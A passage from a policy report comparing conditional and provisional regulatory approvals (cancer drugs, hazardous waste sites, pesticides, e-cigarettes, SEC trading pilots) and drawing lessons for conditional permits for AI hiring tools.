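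In Europe more than half of the medicines were still conditional, and the median time to a decision was 4.46 years. The deadlines that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list suggest that the long waits came from the schedules regulators had agreed to, rather than from companies being late. Of the fourteen medicines still conditional in March 2025, only four had passed the date of their last obligation. For the other ten that date was still ahead, and for five of those it fell in 2027 or 2028. Spain, the one country whose health service the researchers examined, began paying for these medicines after a median of 2.38 years, well before most of the decisions.

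Yearly renewal has not made companies finish their required studies on time either. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) matched 21 cancer drug-use pairs across the two systems. After a median of 7.25 years, 61% of the studies that companies owed under the European route were delayed, against 40% under the American one. The sample is small, and only four of the 21 pairs went through the conditional route in both systems, so the comparison cannot show that the European system causes more delay. Still, it is hard to believe from these results that an annual expiry date is enough by itself to keep studies on schedule.

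The default can still work when regulators use it. The EU declined to renew its authorisation of the blood-cancer drug belantamab mafodotin after about three years. But the thyroid-cancer drug vandetanib had been conditionally approved for eleven years when regulators narrowed its use, and in 2024 they were still debating ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after ten years of conditional approval.

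### Starting the study before approval

The most useful finding for anyone designing a condition comes from Tibau and colleagues, who found that unproven uses of drugs left the market sooner when the confirmatory study was already under way at the time the FDA granted accelerated approval. Among the indications that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 3.81 years if the study had begun by then and 7.31 years if it had not.

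The drugs that succeeded followed the same pattern. In a companion paper, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.78 years when the study was already running at approval and 5.59 years when it was not.

The conversion figures are more reliable than the withdrawal figures. The conversion figures cover 102 indications, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers compared eighteen factors without correcting for the number of tests, but a result this strong would still be statistically significant after correction. The withdrawal figures cover only 31 indications. The counts in the two papers together imply that the study had begun in 19 of these and not in 12. The times to withdrawal also overlap, with the middle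 half ranging from 2.8 to 6.3 years where the study had begun and from 2.7 to 9.8 years where it had not.

An early start is a much weaker predictor of whether the drug will work. By the same counts, 19% of the indications with a study already running were withdrawn, against 36% of the others. This difference was statistically significant until Tibau and colleagues corrected for having tested many factors, which produces some links by chance (p = 0.08 after correction). Companies may also be more willing to pay for a large trial early when a drug is promising, in which case the early start would be a sign of a good drug rather than a cause of success.

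The effect on speed is easier to explain. A trial that starts sooner usually ends sooner, and patients are more willing to join one before they can get the drug from their own doctor. Most manufacturers Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed supported an early start for this reason.

Financial incentives also matter. The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Increased Prescribing After Accelerated vs Regular Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes 2025 research on how quickly doctors adopt these drugs. Because uptake is rapid and prices do not rise after conversion to regular approval, the researchers concluded that manufacturers have "little incentive" to finish their studies quickly. Before approval, a company that wants to sell its drug has a strong incentive to start those studies.

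### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena, a synthetic hormone, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that in the original trial, published in 2003, 36.3% of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% of those on a placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 with early birth as the surrogate measure, but the company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

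The confirmatory trial, which was larger and covered several countries, found no reduction in births before 35 weeks or in illness among newborns, according to *Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes*. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on sale until the agency forced it off the market in April 2023, twelve years after approval. The dispute took thirty months, more than four times as long as the FDA's original review of the drug, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

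In December 2022, while the dispute continued, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can also use a new, faster procedure to withdraw approval if a study fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) quoted a critic who objected that most of these powers are optional.

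The first drug to go through the new procedure was Pepaxto, for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its confirmatory trial had missed its goal and suggested that patients on the drug died sooner. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, reconstruct the steps:

- On 7 July 2023 the FDA sent notice of the proposed withdrawal, with its reasons. The company had 15 business days to say whether it would appeal and 30 days to do so.
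- On 4 August the company appealed, and later that month the FDA invited public comments.
- On 2 October both sides argued their case at a two-hour online meeting before a senior official who had not made the proposal.
- On 23 February 2024 the official ordered the withdrawal, rejecting the company's request to keep the approval, perhaps for fewer patients, during further studies.

Withdrawing Pepaxto's approval took about seven months from the notice, compared with eleven for the cancer drug Avastin in 2011 and thirty for Makena. An advisory committee had already met and voted 14 to 2 against Pepaxto in September 2022, so the company had no right to a second hearing before the committee, which probably shortened the process. The formal approval still lasted seventeen months after that vote. The delay affected patients less than it might have because the company had stopped selling the drug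 in the United States in October 2021.

### How the FDA has used its powers since

Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six for cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. In most cases the company gave up the indication when the FDA asked, and only the makers of Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto have appealed. The law does not explain the whole increase, because the FDA had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress passed it.

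Withdrawals also seem to be getting faster. One analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite puts the average time to withdrawal at 9.5 years for 1992 to 2013 and 3.2 years for 2014 to 2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because a drug that the FDA approved in 2019 can appear in these figures only if it was withdrawn quickly. Slower withdrawals will raise the average later.

One conditional approval ended this autumn much as the system's designers would want. The FDA had approved Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. In the 724-person confirmatory trial, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the company published these results on 12 June 2026 and that the FDA withdrew the indication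 on 30 September.

That is less than four months. For four earlier cancer indications, the interval between bad results and withdrawal had ranged from one to 47 months, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025). Even so, doctors had been able to prescribe Zepzelca for this use for more than six years. Serious side effects were, however, much rarer than with chemotherapy, at 35% against 64%.

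The record outside cancer is worse. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. FDA staff had thought a muscle protein would need to reach about 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit, but it stayed below 1% in the trials. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

The FDA then granted regular approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, although the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that shipments stop instead of following its withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and the FDA let treatment resume for patients who could still walk.

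The requirement for an early start has exceptions too. In September 2025 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, for a disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The manufacturer had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, and the FDA let it start enrolling patients after approval, in early 2026. Under a strict rule, a company that small might not have been able to bring the drug to market. But such exceptions are most tempting when a disease has few patients, which is also when a late study is hardest to finish.

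The 2022 powers do not cover conditions the FDA attaches to ordinary approvals. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, and required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the manufacturer had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. In the meantime the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

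### Emergency use authorisation

The FDA can also authorise products temporarily in an emergency. Once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it, the agency can authorise an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, if it may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate alternative exists. "May be effective" is a lower standard than accelerated approval requires. The authorisation ends when the declaration does, unless the FDA revokes it earlier.

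On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19, on very weak evidence. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days later, after a large randomised trial in Britain had found that the drug did not reduce deaths. Makena's withdrawal took thirty months, counting only from the proposal to withdraw it. The hydroxychloroquine authorisation ended sooner in large part because the holder of an emergency authorisation has no comparable legal right to a long appeal, and because the British trial enrolled thousands of patients within weeks and did not depend on a manufacturer.

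The end of the emergency played no part in this, because the pandemic had barely begun. The end of an emergency is also an unreliable limit on authorisations. The American public health emergency for Covid-19 expired in May 2023, but the separate declarations behind the authorisations stayed in force, as did many of the authorisations. Canada instead limited its interim order on Covid-19 products to one year from September 2020, then amended its ordinary drug regulations so that the products could move to permanent authorisation.

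### What patients gained, and what cohorts cannot show

The argument for early approval is that some of these drugs proved very good, and patients who needed them could not wait. Tibau and colleagues name trastuzumab deruxtecan, for a form of breast cancer, among the treatments that transformed care. Europe conditionally approved it in January 2021 based on studies without a comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 58% of patients. European guidelines now give it their highest grade of recommendation for that use. Its approval was still conditional in March 2025, three years after its last obligation fell due, so a drug whose approval remains conditional is not always of doubtful benefit.

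Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 American patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. The average gain was about three and a half months, but some patients gained years and others nothing. Merck says that its cancer drug Keytruda arrived about three years sooner than it would have through ordinary approval.

Any such estimate depends on an assumption about when the drugs would otherwise have arrived. Cohort studies cannot supply it, because they follow drugs that the FDA approved early, with no comparison group of similar drugs that it held back. Without the early route, some companies might have run their large trials sooner, and others might have abandoned the drug. The FDA might also have approved many of the same drugs on the same surrogates with no condition. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval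 in oncology*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports a July 2026 study which found that, over two decades, most cancer drug approvals for adults were regular approvals for wider uses, based on surrogate measures. If regular approval on surrogates is the realistic alternative, a condition that companies meet late is better than none.

Cohorts also count each indication once, whether it reached fifty patients or fifty thousand. A withdrawal rate of 19% is therefore a poor guide to how many people were harmed. It doesn't show how often conditional approval goes wrong either, since some withdrawals show that the system is working as intended. Approvals that continue after a study has failed or fallen badly behind are closer to wrongful persistence. A federal inspector found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third, had trials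 past their original completion date. This suggests that the share of drugs that stay on sale without working is lower.

### Conditions for an AI product

Conditional approval loosens a strict rule for new drugs, which nobody may sell without permission, but it would tighten the rules for most AI products. Employers, for example, can already buy hiring software without any regulator's approval. During the EU's sixteen-month postponement, lawmakers could have issued conditional permits that let suppliers keep selling such tools if they produced evidence about them. The drug record suggests four things such a permit would need.

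The condition has to be measurable. For example, a supplier could test its software on old job applications and compare its scores for equally qualified men and women. This is a surrogate measure, because what matters is who gets interviews and jobs once employers use the tool. Passing would justify early sale but should not count as the final proof. The FDA has often accepted one surrogate as confirmation of another, and Liu's figures show how many drugs can pass that way.

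The permit should name the study, which should begin before the tool is sold. Some employers could use the tool while others keep their existing method, and an outside researcher could compare the results. Once most employers have bought the tool, few will be left for the comparison group, just as patients stop joining a trial when their doctors can prescribe the drug.

The date should fit the product. A median wait of 4.46 years would be too long for software that may change several times a year, and it is more than three times as long as the EU's postponement. Hiring produces results within weeks, so six to twelve months may be enough. A drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trial, but an AI supplier can replace the model behind a tool at any time, so the permit would have to specify which changes require a new study.

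Finally, the permit should lapse unless the regulator decides to extend it. The European experience suggests tying each extension to progress, such as a minimum number of applicants in the study, because yearly renewals based only on paperwork can go on for a decade. Letting a permit lapse should also be easier than withdrawing a drug, because patients may have no other treatment, while most employers could go back to reading applications themselves. It would be harder if people had come to depend on the product, and the regulator would then need a plan for moving them to something else before the permit lapsed.

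## Government audits: provisional permits for waste sites, pesticides and e-cigarettes

Drug regulators supervise a few hundred conditional approvals at a time. Two other American programmes, one for hazardous waste sites and one for pesticides, have let thousands of sites and products continue provisionally. At that scale an agency cannot follow up on every late file, so much depends on what happens when a deadline passes and nobody acts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, audited both programmes. For a third case, e-cigarettes, the evidence comes mainly from a school survey and a lawsuit.

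### Waste sites awaiting a permit

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 requires anyone who treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste to hold a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or an authorised state. Thousands of sites were already running and officials could not review them all at once, so Congress let sites that existed on 19 November 1980 continue under "interim status" until EPA decided on their permits.

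Sites with interim status had to follow weaker rules than sites with final permits, which had to meet all the technical and design standards. GAO's *Hazardous Waste Facilities With Interim Status May Be Endangering Public Health* (1981) describes the interim rules as largely administrative and says EPA did not intend them to give complete protection. Owners therefore had little reason to seek a final permit quickly, and interim status had no end date.

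By July 1983, EPA and the states had issued final permits to 24 of about 8,000 hazardous waste sites, according to GAO's *Interim Report On Inspection, Enforcement, And Permitting Activities At Hazardous Waste Facilities* (1983). EPA expected to finish issuing them by 1990, or possibly 1993. Many owners were not following even the weaker interim rules. In two of the four states GAO visited, 78% of the sites that had to monitor their groundwater were breaking the monitoring rules. The other two states did not know how many were in violation because inspectors had not checked most sites.

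### The 1985 cut-off

In 1984 Congress made interim status expire for sites that failed to act, starting with land disposal sites, such as landfills and waste ponds, where waste can seep into groundwater. Their owners had until 8 November 1985 to apply for a final permit and certify that they met the interim rules on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility. Monitoring normally required at least one well upstream of the waste and three downstream to show whether it was leaking. Financial responsibility meant having money to close the site properly and insurance for anyone it harmed. A site that missed the deadline lost interim status and could no longer legally take waste. EPA then had until November 1988 to decide on the applications.

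GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) reports that 543 of the 1,538 land disposal sites certified compliance and 995 did not. The monitoring rules had applied since 1981, so the government had let hundreds of sites operate for four years even though their owners could not or would not say that they complied.

The cut-off stopped most of these sites from taking waste. By November 1986 EPA had inspected 944 of the 995 and identified 62 that were still operating illegally. The owners' certificates were less reliable. GAO looked at 52 that EPA had accepted and found compliance problems at at least 16 of the sites. EPA tried to close a site only when it had a strong case, which it often lacked, for example where a state had already told the owner that the monitoring was adequate. Certification mostly removed the many owners who were unwilling to sign a false statement.

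### How slowly the sites closed

A site that has stopped taking waste can still leak. EPA's rules gave owners about 14 months to close their sites, which at a landfill usually means covering the waste with a watertight cap to keep rain from washing it into the groundwater. Most of the sites that lost interim status should have finished by January 1987, but GAO's counts show that they did not.

| Date of count | Sites due to close | Closed | Share |
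|---|---|---|---|
| September 1986, three EPA regions only | 458 | 2 | Under 1% |
| December 1987 | 1,161 | 376 | 32% |
| February 1991 | 1,128 | 337 | 30% |
| October 1991, all closing sites | 1,395 | About 430 | 31% |
| October 1991, only sites that lost interim status in 1985 | 837 | 257 | 31% |

The totals differ because GAO did not always count the same sites. According to GAO's *Closure Status of RCRA Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Facilities* (1987), the original 995 had grown to 1,161 by the end of 1987 because some owners who had planned to continue operating changed their minds and EPA discovered sites it had not known about.

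The number of closed sites then appears to fall from 376 to 337. According to a note in GAO's *Limited Progress in Closing and Cleaning Up Contaminated Facilities* (1991), the 1991 figures leave out 255 sites that owners had certified as closed after trying to remove all the waste, and 116 that were closing some units while running others. The 1987 count probably included many of the 255, which may explain the drop. The same omissions may also explain why GAO later put the number of sites that lost interim status in 1985 at 837 instead of 995.

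*Hazardous Waste* (1992), GAO's testimony to Congress in May 1992, gives the figure of 1,395 by adding 558 other closing sites to the 837. In February 1991 there were only 291 others. The increase of 267 in eight months is probably due partly to a change in counting as well as to new closures.

Including the 255 cleared sites in both the closed count and the total for February 1991 gives 592 closed out of 1,383, or 43%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a senior EPA official told GAO that regional offices often failed to record closures. Even on the more generous count that includes the cleared sites, more than half the sites had not closed four years after most of them should have.

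EPA had put its staff on permits for sites whose owners wanted to keep them open, because Congress had set deadlines for those. It also gave its regional offices targets for approving closure plans but none for completing closures. The number of approved plans rose from fewer than 200 in 1986 to more than 800 in early 1991, but far fewer closures were completed. The same official said that EPA had not known how few sites had finished closing. Owners had little incentive to spend money on a site that no longer earned any, and some had gone bankrupt. By 1991, 22 sites had passed to Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, where an average clean-up cost $26 million.

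How much harm the delay did is unknown. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (April 1992) reported serious violations affecting closure at 19 of the 20 closing sites it examined in three states. Many closing sites still lacked adequate monitoring wells, and EPA had not worked out how many. Because owners had not met this monitoring condition, auditors lacked the evidence to tell whether anyone had drunk contaminated water. GAO later recorded that EPA had carried out only one of the six recommendations, to restore groundwater inspections at least every three years.

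Some provisional arrangements from 1980 still exist. That year, EPA banned the open burning of hazardous waste at interim-status sites but made an exception for explosives that could not be safely disposed of in another way. In *Revisions to Standards for the Open Burning/Open Detonation of Waste Explosives* (2024), EPA said it had not meant the exception to be indefinite and proposed stricter rules, since safe alternatives now exist for some of this waste. EPA's *Current Open Burning / Open Detonation Facilities*, a list from March 2025, shows 65 such sites. Four were still in interim status, including the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and 24 of the 61 with permits had permits past their expiry date. An expired permit stays in force if its holder applied for a new one in time, so delays by officials can still extend it without a decision.

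### Pesticides with missing studies

A company must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it in the United States. EPA has to find that the product will not cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment, which for most uses means weighing its risks against its benefits. Congress added conditional registration in 1978 because growing data requirements had become unfair to makers of new products. EPA was having to refuse their products for lack of studies that it had never required for identical products already on sale.

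EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* describes three cases in which the law lets EPA register a pesticide while some data are still missing. The first two are a product that closely resembles one on the market and a new use of an existing product, provided that registration would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. The third is a product with a new active ingredient, which has to meet stricter conditions. The company must have had too little time to produce the missing data since EPA began requiring them, and using the pesticide in the meantime must be in the public interest and not cause unreasonable harm. Companies usually get one to four years to supply the data. If they miss the deadline, EPA may cancel the registration, but the product stays on sale until it does.

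In 2017 a federal appeals court enforced the public-interest test by striking down the conditional registration of a preservative containing tiny silver particles. EPA had assumed, without enough evidence, that the product would replace others that release more silver.

The number of conditionally registered pesticides is disputed. In 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used EPA records to argue that most active registrations were conditional and that some had been so for 20 years or more. EPA then reviewed its records and counted 11,205 conditional registrations among 16,156 active ones, or 69%, but rejected that figure as too high. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) examined EPA's reasons. Staff could not update a product's status in EPA's database after the company had supplied the required data, so the product stayed listed as conditional. Staff had also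 used the label for other purposes, such as requests to reword package warnings. EPA said that most of the genuine cases were near-copies of existing products. NRDC had described the records correctly, but finding the true share would have required reading thousands of paper files.

For the same reason, EPA could not reliably tell whether companies had met their conditions. Each of its 20 product managers handled about 800 registrations, and GAO found them using spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had pointed out the lack of a tracking system in 1986, and EPA had replied that it was building one.

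As a result, some studies went undelivered or unreviewed for years. EPA conditionally registered a weedkiller containing foramsulfuron in 2002, with two studies of its effects on plants due in December 2004. EPA noticed only in 2012 that the studies had never arrived. When asked, the company said it did not intend to supply them, and EPA cancelled the product in February 2013. In another case, a company had submitted a study of the insecticide acetamiprid's effects on honeybees in 2001, but EPA had still not reviewed it in 2012.

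EPA replied that such cases were rare. It had checked 544 conditional registrations for new uses or new ingredients and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this, partly because EPA could not find some of the documents. In 2014 EPA published a list of every new active ingredient it had conditionally registered since the 2000 fiscal year. In the announcement, reproduced in AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014), EPA said that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data. The list is much better evidence than the 96% figure, because outsiders can check it study by study. For example, the September 2022 version shows that a study of ammonium carbamate's effects on algae, due in November 2014, arrived a month early.

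EPA was probably right that most of the data had arrived, and GAO was right that the agency had no dependable way to notice when data were missing. By 2016 EPA had satisfied two of GAO's three recommendations by training its staff, standardising its record-keeping and correcting its website. The third, to finish an automated tracking system, was still open in July 2023, according to GAO's *Pesticides*, 37 years after GAO had first described the tracking problem. In September 2025 EPA's website still described better tracking as work in progress, and its public list of new ingredients ran only to 2023.

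Late data have rarely changed the outcome. EPA officials told GAO that the extra studies had led to minor changes, but they could not recall one that had led them to cancel a registration. By comparison, the FDA has withdrawn 19% of the cancer indications to which it gave accelerated approval. EPA's first judgements may have been sound, since it has to find a pesticide acceptable before registering it, or it may not have examined the late data closely. In 2007 it accepted a required bee study of clothianidin, a neonicotinoid insecticide of the kind the EU later restricted. Three years later it decided that the study had deficiencies, but kept the product registered.

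Even when companies submit data on time, the data cover only what EPA asked for. In August 2010 EPA conditionally registered Imprelis, a weedkiller for lawns, and asked for two more studies, on toxicity and reproduction. The next summer Imprelis was killing Norway spruces and white pines, and EPA ordered the manufacturer, DuPont, to stop selling it. Neither study was about trees, so an auditor checking DuPont's paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

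### E-cigarettes and the postponed review

The FDA claimed authority over e-cigarettes in a rule that took effect in August 2016. Under the 2009 tobacco law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must first show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to the product against the young people who might start using it. Almost every e-cigarette counted as new, so the rule alone would have taken almost all of them off the market immediately. The FDA instead gave companies two years to apply, until August 2018, and allowed products under review to stay on sale for a third year.

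In the summer of 2017 the FDA moved the application deadline for e-cigarettes to August 2022. It also let products stay on sale for as long as the review took, rather than for at most one year. The FDA argued that e-cigarettes might help adults stop smoking and that it needed time to explain what an application should contain.

In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a yearly government survey in schools, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019. Paediatricians and health groups had sued the FDA, and in May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the postponement was unlawful. In July he gave companies ten months to apply and allowed products with an application to stay on sale for up to a year during the review. Because of the pandemic, the court later moved the application deadline to 9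 September 2020.

The postponement explains less of this rise than its timing suggests, because Juul, the high-nicotine brand behind much of the rise, would probably have been on sale during both the 2018 and 2019 surveys even if the FDA had kept to its 2016 dates. Juul was on sale before the 2016 rule and was growing fast before the postponement. Under the original timetable, companies had until August 2018 to apply, a few months after that spring's survey. Products with pending applications could then have stayed on sale legally until August 2019, after the next spring's survey. Juul's maker could have afforded to apply on time.

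The postponement could still have had smaller effects. Without it, firms that could not prepare an application would have had to leave the market in August 2018, and companies about to face a review would have had a reason to be careful about advertising to teenagers. The original decision to let unreviewed products stay on the market for three years deserves more of the blame. Enforcing the law from the first day would have removed Juul before the rise, but it would also have taken e-cigarettes away from adults who had used them to quit smoking.

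Surveys led by the Canadian researcher David Hammond found that vaping among 16- to 19-year-olds also rose sharply in Canada between 2017 and 2018 but hardly changed in England. Canada had just opened its market to high-nicotine products, while England capped nicotine at about a third of the strength of Juul's American version. The comparison is rough because England differed in other ways too, including its advertising rules, but a simple limit on nicotine might have protected American teenagers more than an earlier paperwork deadline.

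The court's deadline does not explain much of the later fall in teenage vaping either. Use among high-school students had fallen to 19.6% in the 2020 survey, which took place before any application was due. By then Juul had withdrawn most of its flavours and Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. An outbreak of lung injuries in 2019 may also have frightened teenagers. Investigators traced it mainly to an additive in illicit cannabis cartridges, which the FDA's review would not have covered. In January 2020 the FDA acted against flavoured cartridges but mostly spared disposable e-cigarettes, and many teenagers switched to those.

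Companies applied for more than six million products by the deadline. A year later the FDA had decided on most of them, nearly always refusing, but it had not finished reviewing the best-selling brands. It first authorised an e-cigarette in October 2021. It refused Juul's application in 2022, suspended the refusal within weeks, and authorised the product in July 2025. By then it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, but shops were still selling many more unauthorised ones.

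### When a deadline passes and nobody acts

These programmes treated silence in very different ways.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Waste sites, 1980 to 1985 | The site carries on | 24 permits for about 8,000 sites by July 1983 |
| Land disposal sites, from November 1985 | The site loses the right to take waste | 995 of 1,538 lost it; EPA identified 62 still operating |
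| Conditional pesticides | The product stays on sale | Some studies still missing after eight years |
| E-cigarettes, 2017 policy | The product stays on sale | A court struck the policy down in 2019 |
| E-cigarettes, 2019 court order | The product loses its protection from enforcement after a year | Millions of applications; many unauthorised products still on sale |

The 1985 cut-off for waste sites worked best because it took effect without an EPA decision. A pesticide with overdue studies stays on sale until an official notices and starts a cancellation, and EPA could take a decade to notice. The e-cigarette order fell between the two because products lost their protection automatically, but the FDA still had to pursue each seller.

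The requirements for avoiding the penalty also matter. Waste companies had to apply and certify that they already met two demanding sets of rules, and companies did so for only a third of the sites. E-cigarette companies only had to file an application to stay on the market for another year, and they filed millions. If an application is enough to keep a product on sale, companies will apply even for products with no chance of approval.

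An automatic penalty also works only against the violations it covers. Owners who lost interim status had to stop taking waste, but the law set no similar penalty for failing to close a site, and most of them left their sites unclosed for years. Such a penalty can be unfair when the agency causes the delay, since a company that has done everything required should not lose its business because officials are behind. The 1984 law handled this sensibly by letting owners who did their part by 1985 keep operating while EPA used its three years.

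Congress also put pressure on EPA. According to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988), the 1984 amendments set many deadlines that "imposed specific controls if EPA failed to" act. Under one of them, companies could no longer put the remaining hazardous wastes in the ground if EPA had not set treatment standards for them by May 1990. EPA issued the last of these standards that month. A ban would have hurt industry most, so companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay had a reason to want the standards on time.

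The EU's exemption for AI systems already on the market, such as existing hiring tools, resembles interim status for waste sites before 1984, because suppliers do not have to do anything to keep it. Lawmakers could end the exemption on a fixed date for any supplier that had not certified a few things an inspector can check, such as a completed bias test and a named person responsible for the system. Experience with the waste sites suggests that many suppliers would not certify, and regulators would then know which tools to look at first.

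## Experiments and natural experiments: temporary rules in finance

Auditors could count the waste sites that kept operating under weak rules, but they could not say how much cleaner the groundwater would have been under strict ones. Measuring that requires similar sites, products or firms under different rules at the same time. Finance comes closest to providing such a comparison. Regulators have applied temporary rules to some stocks or countries and not to others, and exchanges record every trade, so researchers can compare the groups day by day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has twice set up the comparison on purpose.

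### Suspending the short-sale rule, 2005 to 2007

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In 1938 the SEC restricted short selling in falling markets with a price test. Traders could sell exchange-listed shares short only above the last price, or at the last price if the most recent price change had been a rise. Supporters thought the test prevented "bear raids", in which short sellers push a price down to profit from the fall.

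Officials had doubted the test for decades. According to *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation*, an SEC study in 1963 suggested that the rules had not prevented the harm they were aimed at, with the caveat that the data were weak. In 1976 the SEC proposed temporarily suspending the test to see how markets behaved without it, but it did not run that trial until 2005.

According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), staff sorted the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies, by exchange and then by trading volume, and chose every third company for the pilot. The selection was not random, but no one could choose individual stocks, and the pilot group was statistically similar to the rest before the trial began. From 2 May 2005, traders could sell about 1,000 pilot stocks short without any price test, while the old rules still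 applied to the other 2,000.

Short sales rose as a share of trading in the pilot stocks, so the test had been limiting short selling. Overall trading costs hardly changed. Prices varied more within the day for smaller companies and less for larger ones. On the first day the exchange-listed pilot stocks returned 0.24 percentage points less than the others, but over six months the two groups had similar returns.

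Staff looked for bear raids by counting sudden price moves that reversed within minutes. If short sellers had been forcing prices down, falls that reversed should have become more common in the pilot stocks, but rises that reversed should not have. Both increased by about the same amount, and the increase disappeared over half-hour periods. Staff acknowledged that this method could not directly prove or rule out manipulation.

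The trial was due to end in April 2006, but the SEC extended it to August 2007 so that the pilot stocks would not return to the old rule while the commissioners decided whether to keep that rule. In the summer of 2007 the SEC abolished the test for all stocks and barred exchanges from keeping their own tests.

Most commenters supported the repeal. According to the SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), the New York Stock Exchange warned that the trial could not show what happens in an unusually rapid and large market decline, because none had occurred during it. Another commenter wanted a "circuit breaker" that would restrict short selling after a 10% fall. The SEC repealed the rule without adding one, and the market crashed about fourteen months later.

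In February 2010 the SEC brought back a limited restriction on short selling (SEC 2010). When a stock falls 10% in a day, short sellers may sell it only above the best current bid for the rest of that day and the next. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uptick Rule* notes that several studies, including an internal SEC one, cast doubt on whether the 2007 repeal had harmed the market. The trial's finding was probably right for ordinary markets, but the trial did not cover falling markets, for which the SEC had written the 1938 test.

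### Widening price steps, 2016 to 2018

A price step, or tick, is the smallest amount by which two quoted prices may differ. For most American shares it fell from 12.5 cents in the 1990s to one cent in 2001. The number of companies going public also fell, from 849 in 1996 to 87 in 2003. Some market participants blamed the smaller steps, arguing that dealers earned too little on small companies' shares to trade them or publish research on them.

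The evidence for this was poor. SEC staff told Congress in 2012 that many other things had changed at once, including the end of the technology boom and the growth of private investment. Politicians were keener, and in February 2014 the House of Representatives voted 412 to 4 for a bill to widen the steps for smaller companies, though it never became law. The SEC chose to experiment instead because, according to its *Joint Industry Plans* (2015), both the benefits and the costs might be large and nobody knew which would be greater.

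This trial was properly randomised. According to Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018), which the exchanges commissioned, they identified 2,399 companies worth up to $3 billion whose shares did not trade heavily. They sorted these by size, share price and trading volume, and drew three test groups of 400 at random from across the categories. The remaining companies formed the control group. The new tick sizes applied from 3 October 2016.

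The main cost to an investor is the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. Supporters hoped mainly for more shares on offer at those prices.

| Group | Rule | Change in spread | Change in shares displayed at the best prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One-cent steps | +0.7% | +25% |
| Test 1 | Quotes in five-cent steps | +14.5% | +335% |
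| Test 2 | Quotes and most trades in five-cent steps | +13.7% | +369% |
| Test 3 | As test 2, with limits on matching quoted prices away from the exchanges | +23.6% | +471% |

Much of the large gain shown in the last column comes from how orders are counted. Orders that would spread over five prices with one-cent steps gather at one price with five-cent steps. When Rosenblatt Securities added up all the orders within five or ten cents of the best price, the first two test groups had little more on offer than the control group, while the third, which had an extra restriction, clearly had more.

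The effects also differed widely between stocks. Spreads that had been very small nearly tripled in every test group, while those that had been around ten cents or more narrowed by 6% to 17%, compared with 2% in the control group. The five-cent step therefore hurt investors in shares that had been cheap to trade and may have slightly helped investors in shares that had been expensive to trade.

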